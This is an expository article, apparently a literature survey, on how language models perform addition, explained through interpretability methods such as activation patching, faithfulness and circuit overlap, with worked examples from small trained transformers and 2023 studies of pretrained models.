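# From Addition Circuits to Word Problems: Explaining Language Models Through Mechanisms They Reuse

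## The 2021 proposal and the concepts it needs

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine the quantities a neural network computes between input and output to try to work out how it produces its answers. Most of their results concern one narrow behaviour, such as how a model adds two small numbers. A large language model has many behaviours, so researchers would like to know whether explaining one helps explain others. Arithmetic is well suited to studying this because a sum has one right answer and can appear as an equation, a line of code or part of a short story.

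The proposal comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a Stanford report that coined the term *foundation model* for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Its standard example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The interpretability chapter, by John Hewitt, Armin Thomas and three co-authors, separates what a model does from why it does it (which features of the prompt or the training data led to the answer) and how it does it (which internal steps produce the answer). For example, after a few worked examples of adding small numbers, GPT-3 usually got a new sum right. This shows what the model does, but not whether it handles every pair of numbers by the same steps, or whether those steps resemble addition or only correlate with it.

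### From sums to word problems

A *word problem* is an arithmetic question told as a short story, such as "Mia has 5 apples and picks 3 more. How many does she have?" Hewitt, Thomas and their co-authors proposed to first find a language model's *mechanism* for addition, and then check whether the model uses it as an intermediate step in solving word problems. A mechanism here is the sequence of internal computations the model performs to add.

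If it does, they expected three gains. The easiest to achieve is a partial explanation of how the model solves word problems. Knowing how the model adds, and that it adds the same way in the middle of a story, explains one step of the solution. We would still need to explain how the model finds the two numbers among the words and how it selects addition.

They also expected reuse to increase confidence that the model has general notions of quantity and addition, rather than some other correlation or heuristic. The reasoning is inductive. A mechanism known only from digits on either side of a plus sign might depend on that format. If the same mechanism appears in a word problem about apples, with no plus sign, that dependence becomes much less likely. How strongly reuse supports the conclusion depends on what the mechanism is, since a model could reuse a patchwork of partial rules as readily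 as a textbook algorithm.

Finally, knowing that the model adds should make it easier to predict which parts of the input it relies on and what it will output. In the problem about Mia's apples, changing the name or the fruit should leave the answer at 8, and changing the 3 to a 4 should raise it to 9. Anyone can check these predictions without looking inside the model, so this claim is the hardest to defend with a persuasive story about neurons if the predictions fail.

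If the model does not use its addition mechanism, the chapter recommends "healthy skepticism" that the mechanism is truly addition, and a search for what the model uses instead. This seems slightly too strong. A model could have one sound way of adding in equations and a different, equally sound way in stories. Finding no reuse would be stronger evidence that the mechanism isn't general than that it isn't addition.

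Beyond arithmetic, the 2021 proposal describes a spectrum between "one model" and "many models". At the "one model" end, a foundation model uses a limited stock of general mechanisms across all its tasks, so characterising those mechanisms would explain most of its behaviour. At the other end, it works like a large collection of independent experts, and an explanation of one task need not inform anyone about another. According to the proposal, the parameters GPT-3 uses for arithmetic are unlikely to have much to do with those it uses to translate English into French. The proposal also raises the question of whether responses to slightly different wordings come from the same mechanism, since GPT-3 classified film reviews with different accuracy depending on whether the prompt ended with "Her sentiment towards the film was" or "My overall feeling was that the movie was". Where mechanisms are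 independent, researchers have to analyse every adaptation of the model afresh, and each new one brings "profound uncertainty". Addition in equations and addition in stories are a favourable case for finding a shared mechanism, since both need the same calculation, so failure to find one would be more informative about the spectrum than success.

Bommasani and colleagues caution that the number of possible representations and mechanisms inside a foundation model is vast, and that the available methods often capture only a small part of the model. Researchers who find an addition mechanism therefore still do not know how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for.

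### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or numbers. In Meta's Llama-3 models, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token, so "226 - 68 =" is four tokens and the answer, 158, is one more. These models are popular for work on arithmetic largely because this lets researchers study one prediction at one position instead of following an answer digit by digit.

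The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components. The first, *attention*, moves information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. For example, a head at the "=" sign can copy in information about the 226 three tokens earlier. The second, the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block), then works on each position separately. Both components add their output to the vector at a position rather than overwriting it. The running total is the *residual stream*, which every later layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

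An MLP consists of thousands of *neurons*. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, write its output, leaving aside bias terms, as

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i H_i \mathbf{V}_i, \qquad H_i = \sigma(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{K}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that the MLP reads, $\mathbf{K}_i$ is the neuron's key, $\mathbf{V}_i$ is its value and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The key determines which pattern makes the neuron fire, and $H_i$, the neuron's *activation*, measures how strongly it fires on this input. The neuron adds its fixed value vector, scaled by $H_i$, to the residual stream. Some value vectors directly raise the logits of particular number tokens, while others add information that later layers use.

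Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a neuron in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B that responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. They call this kind of rule inside the calculation a *heuristic* because it holds for only some inputs. Other writers use the word differently, for a shortcut taken from the wording of a problem, such as adding whenever the word "more" appears.

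### Circuits, ablation and patching

A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a given task. A component can be a whole attention head, a whole MLP, or a single neuron. Researchers identify which components belong to a circuit by altering them and observing how the model's output changes.

The bluntest intervention is *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Mean ablation also causes less unintended disruption, because the average preserves general information about the task. But if the average comes from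 arithmetic prompts, it still carries the information that the prompt is arithmetic, so the resulting circuit may omit the components that recognise this.

*Activation patching* is more selective. Instead of deleting an activation, the researcher copies it from one run of the model into another and measures how the answer changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. Take "5 + 3 =" as the clean prompt and "5 - 3 =" as the corrupted one. In the clean run the model answers 8 and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run it answers 2. The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, except that one component, say the MLP of a middle layer at the "=" position, receives its stored activation from the clean run. With invented but plausible logits:

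| Run | Logit of "8" | Logit of "2" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: "5 + 3 =" | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted: "5 - 3 =" | 10 | 14 | -4 |
| Corrupted, with one MLP patched | 13 | 11 | 2 |

The last column is the *logit difference*, LD: the logit of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. The recovered fraction compares the patched run with both of the others:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = 0.75$$

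This single MLP restores three quarters of the gap, enough to put 8 back ahead of 2. An attention head that moved the difference only from -4 to -3.6 would score 0.05. Logits are a better measure than probabilities here because each component adds to the residual stream, and those additions change the logits roughly additively. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

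The components that patching can find depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. "5 + 3 =" and "5 - 3 =" differ only in the operator, so patching between them picks out components that carry the operation or depend on it. A head that only copies the 5 will score nothing, even if it is essential, because it does the same thing in both runs. Tracing the numbers requires a pair that differs in an operand, such as "5 + 3 =" and "5 + 4 =". Nikankin and colleagues change the operands and the operator together, patching activations from a random other sum such as "21 + 17 =" into "226 - 68 =". This is a sensible way to find every component involved in a calculation, but it is poorly suited to telling their roles apart.

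Their experiment also copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run, the reverse of the worked example. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the model needs that component to keep its answer. The two tests can give different results. If the answer requires two heads, restoring only one in the corrupted run does not recover the answer, but corrupting either one in the clean run breaks it. If either head alone is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one has no effect because the other takes over.

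Patching a component can also recover a high fraction of the difference when earlier components did most of the computation. In the clean run, a component in a late layer receives the output of everything before it, so copying its activation also copies the results of that earlier computation. In the extreme case, patching the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer recovers 100% of the difference, but we learn nothing from it about how the model adds.

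Patching every neuron in turn requires a separate run for each, which becomes expensive in a model with hundreds of thousands of them. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together from gradients, the slopes that show how sensitively the output responds to small changes in each activation $a$:

$$\text{estimated change in LD} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a}$$

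The gradient is taken from the corrupted run. If a neuron's activation is 0.2 in that run and 1.2 in the clean run, and the gradient is 0.4, the logit difference is estimated to rise by 0.4, or 5% of the gap of 8 in the table. The formula assumes that the logit difference changes linearly with the activation, so the estimate can be wrong where it doesn't. To deal with this, Naganna and colleagues use attribution patching to shortlist 2,000 neurons in each layer, then rank the shortlist by exact patching and keep the top 200.

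### Faithfulness and overlap

Patching components one by one produces a list of suspects. Whether the list adds up to a working circuit is a separate matter, and *faithfulness* is the usual measure of it: the share of the full model's performance on a task that remains when only the circuit is left working. Nikankin and colleagues replace the activations of all components outside the circuit $c$ with their averages and compute

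$$F(c) = \frac{\mathrm{NL}(c) - \mathrm{NL}(\emptyset)}{\mathrm{NL}(M) - \mathrm{NL}(\emptyset)}$$

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. $M$ is the intact model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component's output replaced by its average. On prompts that the intact model answers correctly, $\mathrm{NL}(M)$ is 1. If $\mathrm{NL}(\emptyset)$ were 0.4 and $\mathrm{NL}(c)$ were 0.97, faithfulness would be $(0.97 - 0.4) / (1 - 0.4) = 0.95$.

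The reported average faithfulness for Llama-3-8B is 0.96 over the four basic operations. NL falls below 1 exactly when some other token outscores the right one, so a faithfulness of 0.95 on a single prompt means the circuit's answer is wrong by a small margin. An average of 0.96 could come from many correct answers and a few badly wrong ones, or from a great many slightly wrong ones, so it does not show that 96% of answers were correct.

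Faithfulness scores can exceed 1. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) attributes this to attention heads that push the model away from the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the whole model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that such scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how the researcher ablates, so a score is not a property of the circuit alone.

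To compare the circuits for two tasks, researchers compute their *overlap*, the components they share divided by the components in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Overlap is also called Jaccard similarity or intersection over union. Two circuits of 200 neurons each, with 100 in common, have an overlap of 100/300, or about 0.33. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports overlaps between 0.20 and 0.30 for most pairs of circuits for tasks that manipulate sequences. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting, which are similar operations, have higher overlaps of 0.36 to 0.42.

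Such figures need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of 200 neurons from a layer of 14,000 would share about three, for an overlap below 0.01, so 0.33 would be far above chance. But if each random set contained half of the layer, 0.33 is the overlap we would expect. Circuit size also depends partly on the researcher's choices. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which reports overlap as the proportion of shared components, warns that the field has no well-defined criterion for when a component counts as part of a circuit.

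How much two circuits overlap also depends on the unit counted. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) divides pairs of circuits into a shared core and task-specific parts, and whole MLP blocks make up the vast majority of the core. Two tasks could share an MLP block while relying on different neurons inside it, and even shared neurons might perform different computations in the two tasks. The 2021 proposal needs *reuse*, which means that the same components perform the same computation in both tasks, while overlap alone establishes only that the components are the same.

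### How a model might answer a word problem

A model that answers 8 to the question about Mia's apples may be using the same mechanism it uses for "5 + 3 =". If so, ablating the addition circuit found on equations should also damage the model's answers to stories. The circuits found separately on equations and stories should overlap far more than expected by chance, and copying activations from the model's run on an equation into its run on a story should change its answer predictably.

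The model may instead have learned a separate mechanism for addition in stories. Its circuits for equations and stories would then overlap little, and removing the equation circuit would leave its performance on stories mostly intact. Naganna and colleagues raise a related question about models that solve a sum in one format but fail on the same sum in another. A different circuit may have handled the failed version, or the same circuit may have run with different activations, and the wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which.

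Or the model may have produced 8 without computing a sum, by relying on surface patterns such as a familiar type of story, the word "more", or numbers that often appear together in its training data. We can test this by changing the wording so that the pattern and the correct calculation give different answers. Suppose Mia has 5 apples, which is 3 more than Tom has, and the question is how many Tom has. The correct answer is 2, but a model that adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" will answer 8.

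The model may still have used its addition mechanism to produce the wrong answer, 8. The wording may have led it to choose the wrong operation, and the mechanism may then have added 5 and 3 correctly. One answer can therefore involve both reuse and a surface shortcut. A researcher could be right about how the model adds, and right that it adds this way in stories, and still mispredict its answer about Tom's apples.

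## How small models trained on sums add, 2023 to 2026

To check whether a model reuses its addition mechanism, researchers first need a description of that mechanism. The first detailed descriptions came from small transformers trained only on sums. These networks have only a few layers, so researchers can inspect every part, and they control exactly which sums go into the training data. Because the networks are not trained on English, they provide only indirect evidence about word problems. But they show what forms an addition mechanism can take, and two of the experiments test whether training leads a network to use the same parts for more than one purpose.

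### Modular addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of how a transformer adds. The transformer's task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

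The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input was the two numbers and an "=" sign, each a single token. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. It soon answered all the training sums correctly but still failed on the others. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

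The trained network places each number on several circles. On circle $k$, the number $n$ sits at the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores its two coordinates, $x_n = \cos(w_k n)$ and $y_n = \sin(w_k n)$. Counting up by 113 always leads back to the starting point, so the circle takes care of the remainder automatically. Adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. But the network holds coordinates, not angles, so it has to multiply them:

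$$x_{a+b} = x_a x_b - y_a y_b$$

$$y_{a+b} = y_a x_b + x_a y_b$$

The attention heads and the MLP compute these products. The output weights then compare the resulting position with that of every candidate answer $c$, which gives the logit

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of circle $k$. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so each term peaks at the correct remainder.

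Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On circle 14, the number 100 sits at 140.2° and 50 sits at 70.1°, after removing whole turns. Their coordinates are (-0.768, 0.640) and (0.341, 0.940), and the formulas give

$$x_{150} = (-0.768)(0.341) - (0.640)(0.940) = -0.864$$

$$y_{150} = (0.640)(0.341) + (-0.768)(0.940) = -0.504$$

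This is the point at 210.3°, which is where 37 sits on circle 14. However, 45 is only 3.2° away from it, because eight steps on this circle come to almost exactly one full turn. Circle 14 alone would barely separate the two answers. The other circles do, as the scores show if all five have equal weight:

| Circle | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | -0.990 |
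| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | -0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

There is strong evidence that the network works this way. The formula for the logits, with fitted weights, explains 95% of their variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single circle explains more than 85% of the variance in their activations. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those activations with the values of the expressions, accuracy did not change. They also edited the logits and measured the effect on the network's *loss*, the penalty that training minimises, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced it by 70%. If a second mechanism had been contributing to the answers, the second edit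 should have increased the loss, so what the account leaves out looks like noise.

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers track how it developed during training. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums. Over the next 8,000, the circles took shape, but accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. It jumped only afterwards, as *weight decay*, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers. The network therefore failed on unseen sums for thousands of passes while containing a largely built addition mechanism, which suggests that poor answers are weak evidence that a mechanism is absent.

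Researchers call this way of representing numbers *Fourier features* and have since found versions of it in pretrained language models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports periodic features, combined through the same trigonometric identities, in an image-generating model that learned modular addition from pictures.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

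In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that neural networks can also learn modular addition by a method other than rotation. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The standard kind used the rotation method, which they named Clock. In the other kind, they fixed attention to give the same weight to each position whatever the input. This network also learned to add, but by a different method, which they named Pizza.

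The difference arises because Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Ordinary attention can do this because the weight it gives to a position depends on the input and multiplies the information it copies from there. Constant attention can only add, but that is enough for Pizza, which uses the point halfway between the two numbers.

An ordinary clock face shows how Pizza works. On a clock, 8 + 6 is 2 o'clock. With angles measured clockwise from the 12, the 8 is at 240° and the 6 at 180°, so the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60° after a full turn, which is the position of the 2. For 11 + 3, which is also 2 o'clock, the halfway point lies at 30°, on the opposite side of the centre, and doubling that also gives 60°. All pairs that add up to 2 have their halfway points on this line through the centre,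 and each possible answer has its own line. The network has to determine which line the halfway point is nearest to, which is the same as finding the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains it. It can double the angle approximately by using absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$, and MLP neurons compute absolute values easily.

For a single circle with frequency $w$, the two algorithms produce these logits:

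$$Q_{\text{Clock}}(c) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}(c) = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in Pizza is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. Suppose a Pizza network worked modulo 113 and used circle 14. To add 100 and 50, it must identify 37, the remainder of 150. The two numbers are 70° apart on this circle, so the factor is 0.82 and the network can still identify 37 easily. The sum 77 + 73 is also 150, but those numbers are 178° apart, and the factor drops to 0.014. The halfway point is then so close to the centre that this circle gives almost no information about the answer. A Clock network would score the two sums identically. The Pizza network would have to rely on other circles, such as circle 52, where 77 and 73 are only 57° apart and the factor is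 0.88.

Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in their constant-attention network, whose logits for correct answers varied with the difference between the two inputs. When they kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, with no correct answers for some differences. With three circles, the constant-attention network reached 91.4% and the Clock network reached 100%. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's single-circle logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

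They then trained many networks with attention set at different points between constant and normal. At a fixed width, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention approached normal. Wider networks switched only when attention was closer to normal, presumably because their linear layers were more capable. Changing a network's width or attention can therefore change the algorithm it learns, even when the task stays the same.

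Clock and Pizza together do not account for most of the networks. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy, only 34% arranged their numbers in clean circles. Among transformers with two, three or four layers, 6% to 12% did. The criterion for a clean circle was strict, so some of the other networks may use an imperfect version of Clock or Pizza. But some arranged numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for future work.

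A researcher who searched a Pizza network for Clock would not find it, even though the network adds correctly. This matters for the 2021 proposal, which treated failure to find a known addition mechanism as a reason to doubt that a model adds. Because Clock and Pizza networks can give the same answer to every possible sum, researchers can't tell from accuracy which algorithm a network uses. They can tell from its degrees of confidence, but only if they already know what pattern to look for.

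### Carrying from column to column

Modular addition with one token per number involves no carrying. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied ordinary addition of two five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. Their main network had one layer and three attention heads. Carries travel from right to left, but the network had to write the answer from left to right. It therefore had to produce the first digit immediately after the "=" sign, even though that digit could depend on every column.

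Quirke and Barez found that the network treats the digits of the answer as nearly separate problems. Number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units, and let $s_i$ be the sum of the two digits in column $i$. For the middle digits of the answer, their pseudocode amounts to

$$A_i = \left(s_i + [s_{i-1} \ge 10] + [s_{i-1} = 9]\,[s_{i-2} \ge 10]\right) \bmod 10$$

where a square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The first term adds the column's own digits. The second adds 1 if the column to the right produces a carry. The last covers the case where the column to the right sums to 9 and therefore passes on a carry from the column beyond it.

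The three heads divide this work. For the thousands digit, one head handles the sum of the two thousands digits. Another distinguishes whether the hundreds column produces a carry, sums to exactly 9, or does neither, and the third detects a carry from the tens column. That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP stores the right digit for each, but they did not test this experimentally. There is better evidence for what the heads do. On sums without carries, ablating the head that adds the column's own digits raised the average loss from 0.05 to 3.7, whereas ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

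The formula correctly adds 45 + 55. The units sum to 10 and the tens to 9, so the hundreds digit is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and the answer is 100. In 445 + 555, the units again sum to 10, but both the tens and the hundreds sum to 9. The thousands digit should be 1 because of the carry from the units, three columns away. The formula only accounts for carries from up to two columns away, so it gives a thousands digit of 0, and the full answer is 000000 instead of 001000.

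Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it. Loss was low on cases like 45 + 55 but high where a carry had to pass through two or more nines. We can also work out roughly how often the failure should occur. It takes a column that produces a carry (probability 0.45 for random digits) followed by two columns that sum to 9 (0.1 each). In a five-digit sum there are three places where this can start, so if the formula applied to every digit, it would get

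$$3 \times 0.45 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1.35\%$$

of random sums wrong. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, report 12,621 errors per million for a one-layer network that reproduces the earlier one, or 1.26%. The agreement is encouraging, but rough. The error rate depends on the mix of test questions, and Quirke and Barez had not fully worked out how the network computes the two leading digits. For small models, researchers have gone further and derived proofs of accuracy from the mechanism.

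The account does not explain how the network adds the digits within a column. Adding two digits and dropping the carry is addition modulo 10, which a network could do with the Clock algorithm, with the Pizza algorithm or by memorising all hundred digit pairs. All three would fit the formula equally well.

### Building on an addition circuit

Quirke and colleagues used a second layer to fix the long carries. Their two-layer networks put each column into one of three classes: a definite carry if its digits sum to 10 or more, a possible carry if they sum to 9, and no carry if they sum to 8 or less. A possible carry becomes definite if the column to its right carries into it. In 445 + 555, the units column is a definite carry, which makes the tens and then the hundreds definite, so the thousands digit is 1. The networks compute most of this before writing the first digit of the answer.

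The smallest design that worked had two layers with three attention heads each and reached 99.9999% accuracy. Quirke and colleagues added extra examples of long carries to its training data because random sums rarely contain them. They define a *node* as one attention head or MLP at one token position. The five-digit version used 36 nodes, compared with 21 in the one-layer network, so handling the last 1% or so of sums took 71% more nodes. Seven networks with different sizes, random starting points and training settings all implemented the same algorithm.

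They then put a finished addition network inside a new one. They copied its weights into the first two layers and first three heads of an untrained network that was usually larger, and trained the result on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Some of these mixed networks reached six nines and others five. In one of them, which used 96 nodes, 48 came from the inserted circuit. By ablating nodes, Quirke and colleagues worked out which ones each type of question depended on:

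| Type of question | Nodes used | Inserted nodes used | Share of the 48 inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 | 88% |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 70 | 40 | 83% |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 53 | 29 | 60% |

This was the first deliberate attempt to build a network around a known addition circuit, and the overlap is large. However, training continued to change the inserted weights. A node that originally added two digits typically ended up computing three values at once: their sum, their difference for positive answers and their difference for negative answers. Later parts of the network select the one the question requires. Nodes that had detected carries also learned to detect borrows. So when the mixed network subtracts, it uses many of the components that add, but not all of them are performing the addition computation. Under the 2021 proposal's definition,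 this is only partial reuse.

Attempts to preserve the original circuit support this reading. Quirke and colleagues copied the original addition weights back into the network every 100 training steps. A six-digit network with both heads and MLPs restored this way got 3,120 subtractions per million wrong, while their six-digit networks with freely changing weights got at most five wrong. Only one network had both restored, and it had a different number of layers, so the size of the gap may not be reliable. Still, the gap suggests that subtraction needed the inserted parts to change.

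Inserting the circuit may not have caused the sharing, either. In an expanded version of the work, Quirke and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch on both operations also shared components between the operations, with similar accuracy at six digits. Perhaps this isn't surprising, since addition and subtraction both turn a pair of digits into one digit and then correct it according to the column on the right. They also found that the map of nodes was incomplete. With only the mapped nodes working, the mixed network still chose the right operation but got some subtraction digits wrong. The missing heads delivered the borrow as a group, and ablating any one of them had almost no effect because the others compensated. Restoring about ten nodes raised subtraction accuracy to at least 94%. Percentages like those in the table therefore depend on a method that can miss components with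 backups.

### Looking up a number, then adding it

Subtraction, like addition, was tested on numbers given directly, but in a word problem the model has to find the numbers first. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) built the simplest version of this task. Their network reads a short list of assignments, such as c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, and then a sum to answer modulo 59, such as b + 19, which equals 36. The sum can contain two variables, one or none. There are 12 variables, and random padding between the assignments prevents the network from relying on fixed positions.

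They withheld two kinds of combination from training. The first was about 30% of all number pairs. If 1 + 3 was withheld, the training data contained neither "1 + 3" nor any sum in which variables stood for those numbers. The network later got 99.4% of such sums right. The second was certain variables in one of the two positions in a sum, so the network might train on 14 + b but never on b + 14. It got 99.6% of these sums right.

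These scores do not rule out separate addition mechanisms for written numbers and for variables, so Exoo and colleagues also looked at the internal steps.

The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single MLP. In the first layer, each number in the list picks up the identity of the variable before it, so the 17 carries a tag for b. The "=" position collects the two items in the sum. In the second layer, the "=" position attends to any number whose tag matches a variable in the sum, or to a number written in the sum itself. It copies in both numbers and adds their vectors. The MLP converts the combined vector into the answer.

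The model reuses its MLP to add numbers in largely the same way whether they are written as digits or looked up from variables. Exoo and colleagues compared the vectors entering the MLP for sequences such as "3 + 4" and "b + 4 with b = 3". The vectors were nearly identical when the underlying sum was the same, and much less alike when it was not. They also bypassed the lookup stage, fed the MLP the combined vector for every possible pair of numbers, and got the right answer 99.94% of the time.

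Inside the MLP, the neurons again use Fourier features. Each receives a sum of two waves, one for each number:

$$h_k(n,m) = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{59}n + \alpha_k\right) + \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{59}m + \beta_k\right)$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the two numbers and $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are fixed offsets. Since the MLP receives the two vectors already added together, any multiplication has to happen afterwards. This resembles Pizza more than Clock, although that similarity alone doesn't identify the algorithm.

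The design made this outcome more likely. Exoo and colleagues removed the first layer's MLP because the task did not require it, which left only one MLP that could do the addition. The finding is still informative because the network could have used separate groups of neurons for written and looked-up numbers, and it didn't. But a large language model has dozens of MLPs and much more room for duplicate mechanisms.

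The order in which the network learned its skills helps explain how the shared module arose. Over roughly the first 5,000 steps, the network learned to add written numbers. Accuracy on sums with variables then rose abruptly between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when the lookup began to work. The training objective does not directly reward sharing, but the network already had an accurate addition module, so the easiest way to reduce the remaining errors was to deliver the right numbers to it. Exoo and colleagues support this explanation with a mathematical analysis of a simplified network. In that analysis, once addition is in place, training on sums with one variable pushes the network most strongly towards matching each variable with its assigned number.

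The network needed at least a quarter of all number pairs in training before it could generalise to the rest. It also needed about one sum with two variables for every five sums without variables. With fewer, it could still add but did not generalise to all the two-variable cases.

The training examples never had certain variables, including b, in one place in the sum, and the network failed on sums with b in that place until late in training, at about step 14,500. The addition module was already accurate, but the lookup failed because attention did not retrieve the number assigned to b. Between steps 14,500 and 16,000, that attention improved and the errors largely disappeared.

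## First searches for arithmetic in pretrained models, 2023

Exoo and colleagues left only one MLP in their network, so they knew where to look for the addition. Researchers who study a pretrained language model don't know where to look, because the model learned arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and the same billions of parameters also handle grammar, facts and everything else. In the first studies, in 2023, researchers therefore tried to find out where in such a model a calculation happens, and whether the model uses the same parts for other prompts. The models they studied were small and are now old, but later researchers built on their methods.

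### Locating the calculation

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) examined four models with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia, LLaMA and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic. They used six existing question templates for each of the four basic operations, from "How much is 12 plus 9?" to the bare equation "12 + 9 =". They put two solved examples before each question, but GPT-J still got only 69.3% of the additions right.

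They used activation patching on whole MLPs and whole attention layers, at every position in the prompt. For example, they would patch one MLP's output from "How much is 12 plus 9?" into the run on "How much is 30 plus 5?". If the MLP matters, 21 should become more likely and 35 less likely. Their measure, the *indirect effect*, averages the two relative changes:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(21) - P(21)}{P(21)} + \frac{P(35) - P^*(35)}{P^*(35)}\right]$$

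$P$ is the probability before patching and $P^*$ is the probability afterwards. Suppose the probability of 21 rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and that of 35 falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The two terms are then 4 and 0.5, and the indirect effect is 2.25. The first term can be very large if the probability of 21 is close to zero before patching, but Stolfo and colleagues repeated the measurement with log probabilities and found effects in the same places.

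In GPT-J, the first layer's MLP had a large effect at the positions of the two numbers. At the last position, the large effects came from attention in layers 11 to 18 and from the MLPs around layer 20. This suggests that early layers process the numbers, attention carries them to the last token, and later MLPs produce the result.

However, the later MLPs might only have been passing on information about the two numbers. To check this, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component's output between these questions should still have a large effect if the component carries the numbers, but almost none if it carries the result. They calculated what share of the total MLP effect, on a logarithmic scale, came from the second half of the layers at the last token. In GPT-J, this share was 40.2% when the result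 changed and 4.4% when it stayed the same. In the other three models, it fell from between 33.5% and 43.2% to between 5.8% and 7.5%. The effect of attention at the last token changed much less, which fits the idea that attention carries the numbers.

Further support came from training Pythia on questions with three numbers, which raised its accuracy from 0.9% to 39.7% and the later MLPs' share from 13.5% to 24.7%. But this share was still 13.6% when the result stayed the same, so the components' roles were less clearly separated than with two numbers.

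These experiments locate the result but don't explain how the model calculates it. MLPs could pass the same-result test either by rotating numbers on circles or by combining many partial rules. Nikankin and colleagues later found the same flow of information in Llama-3-8B and studied the calculation inside the MLPs.

### Number words, retrieval and facts

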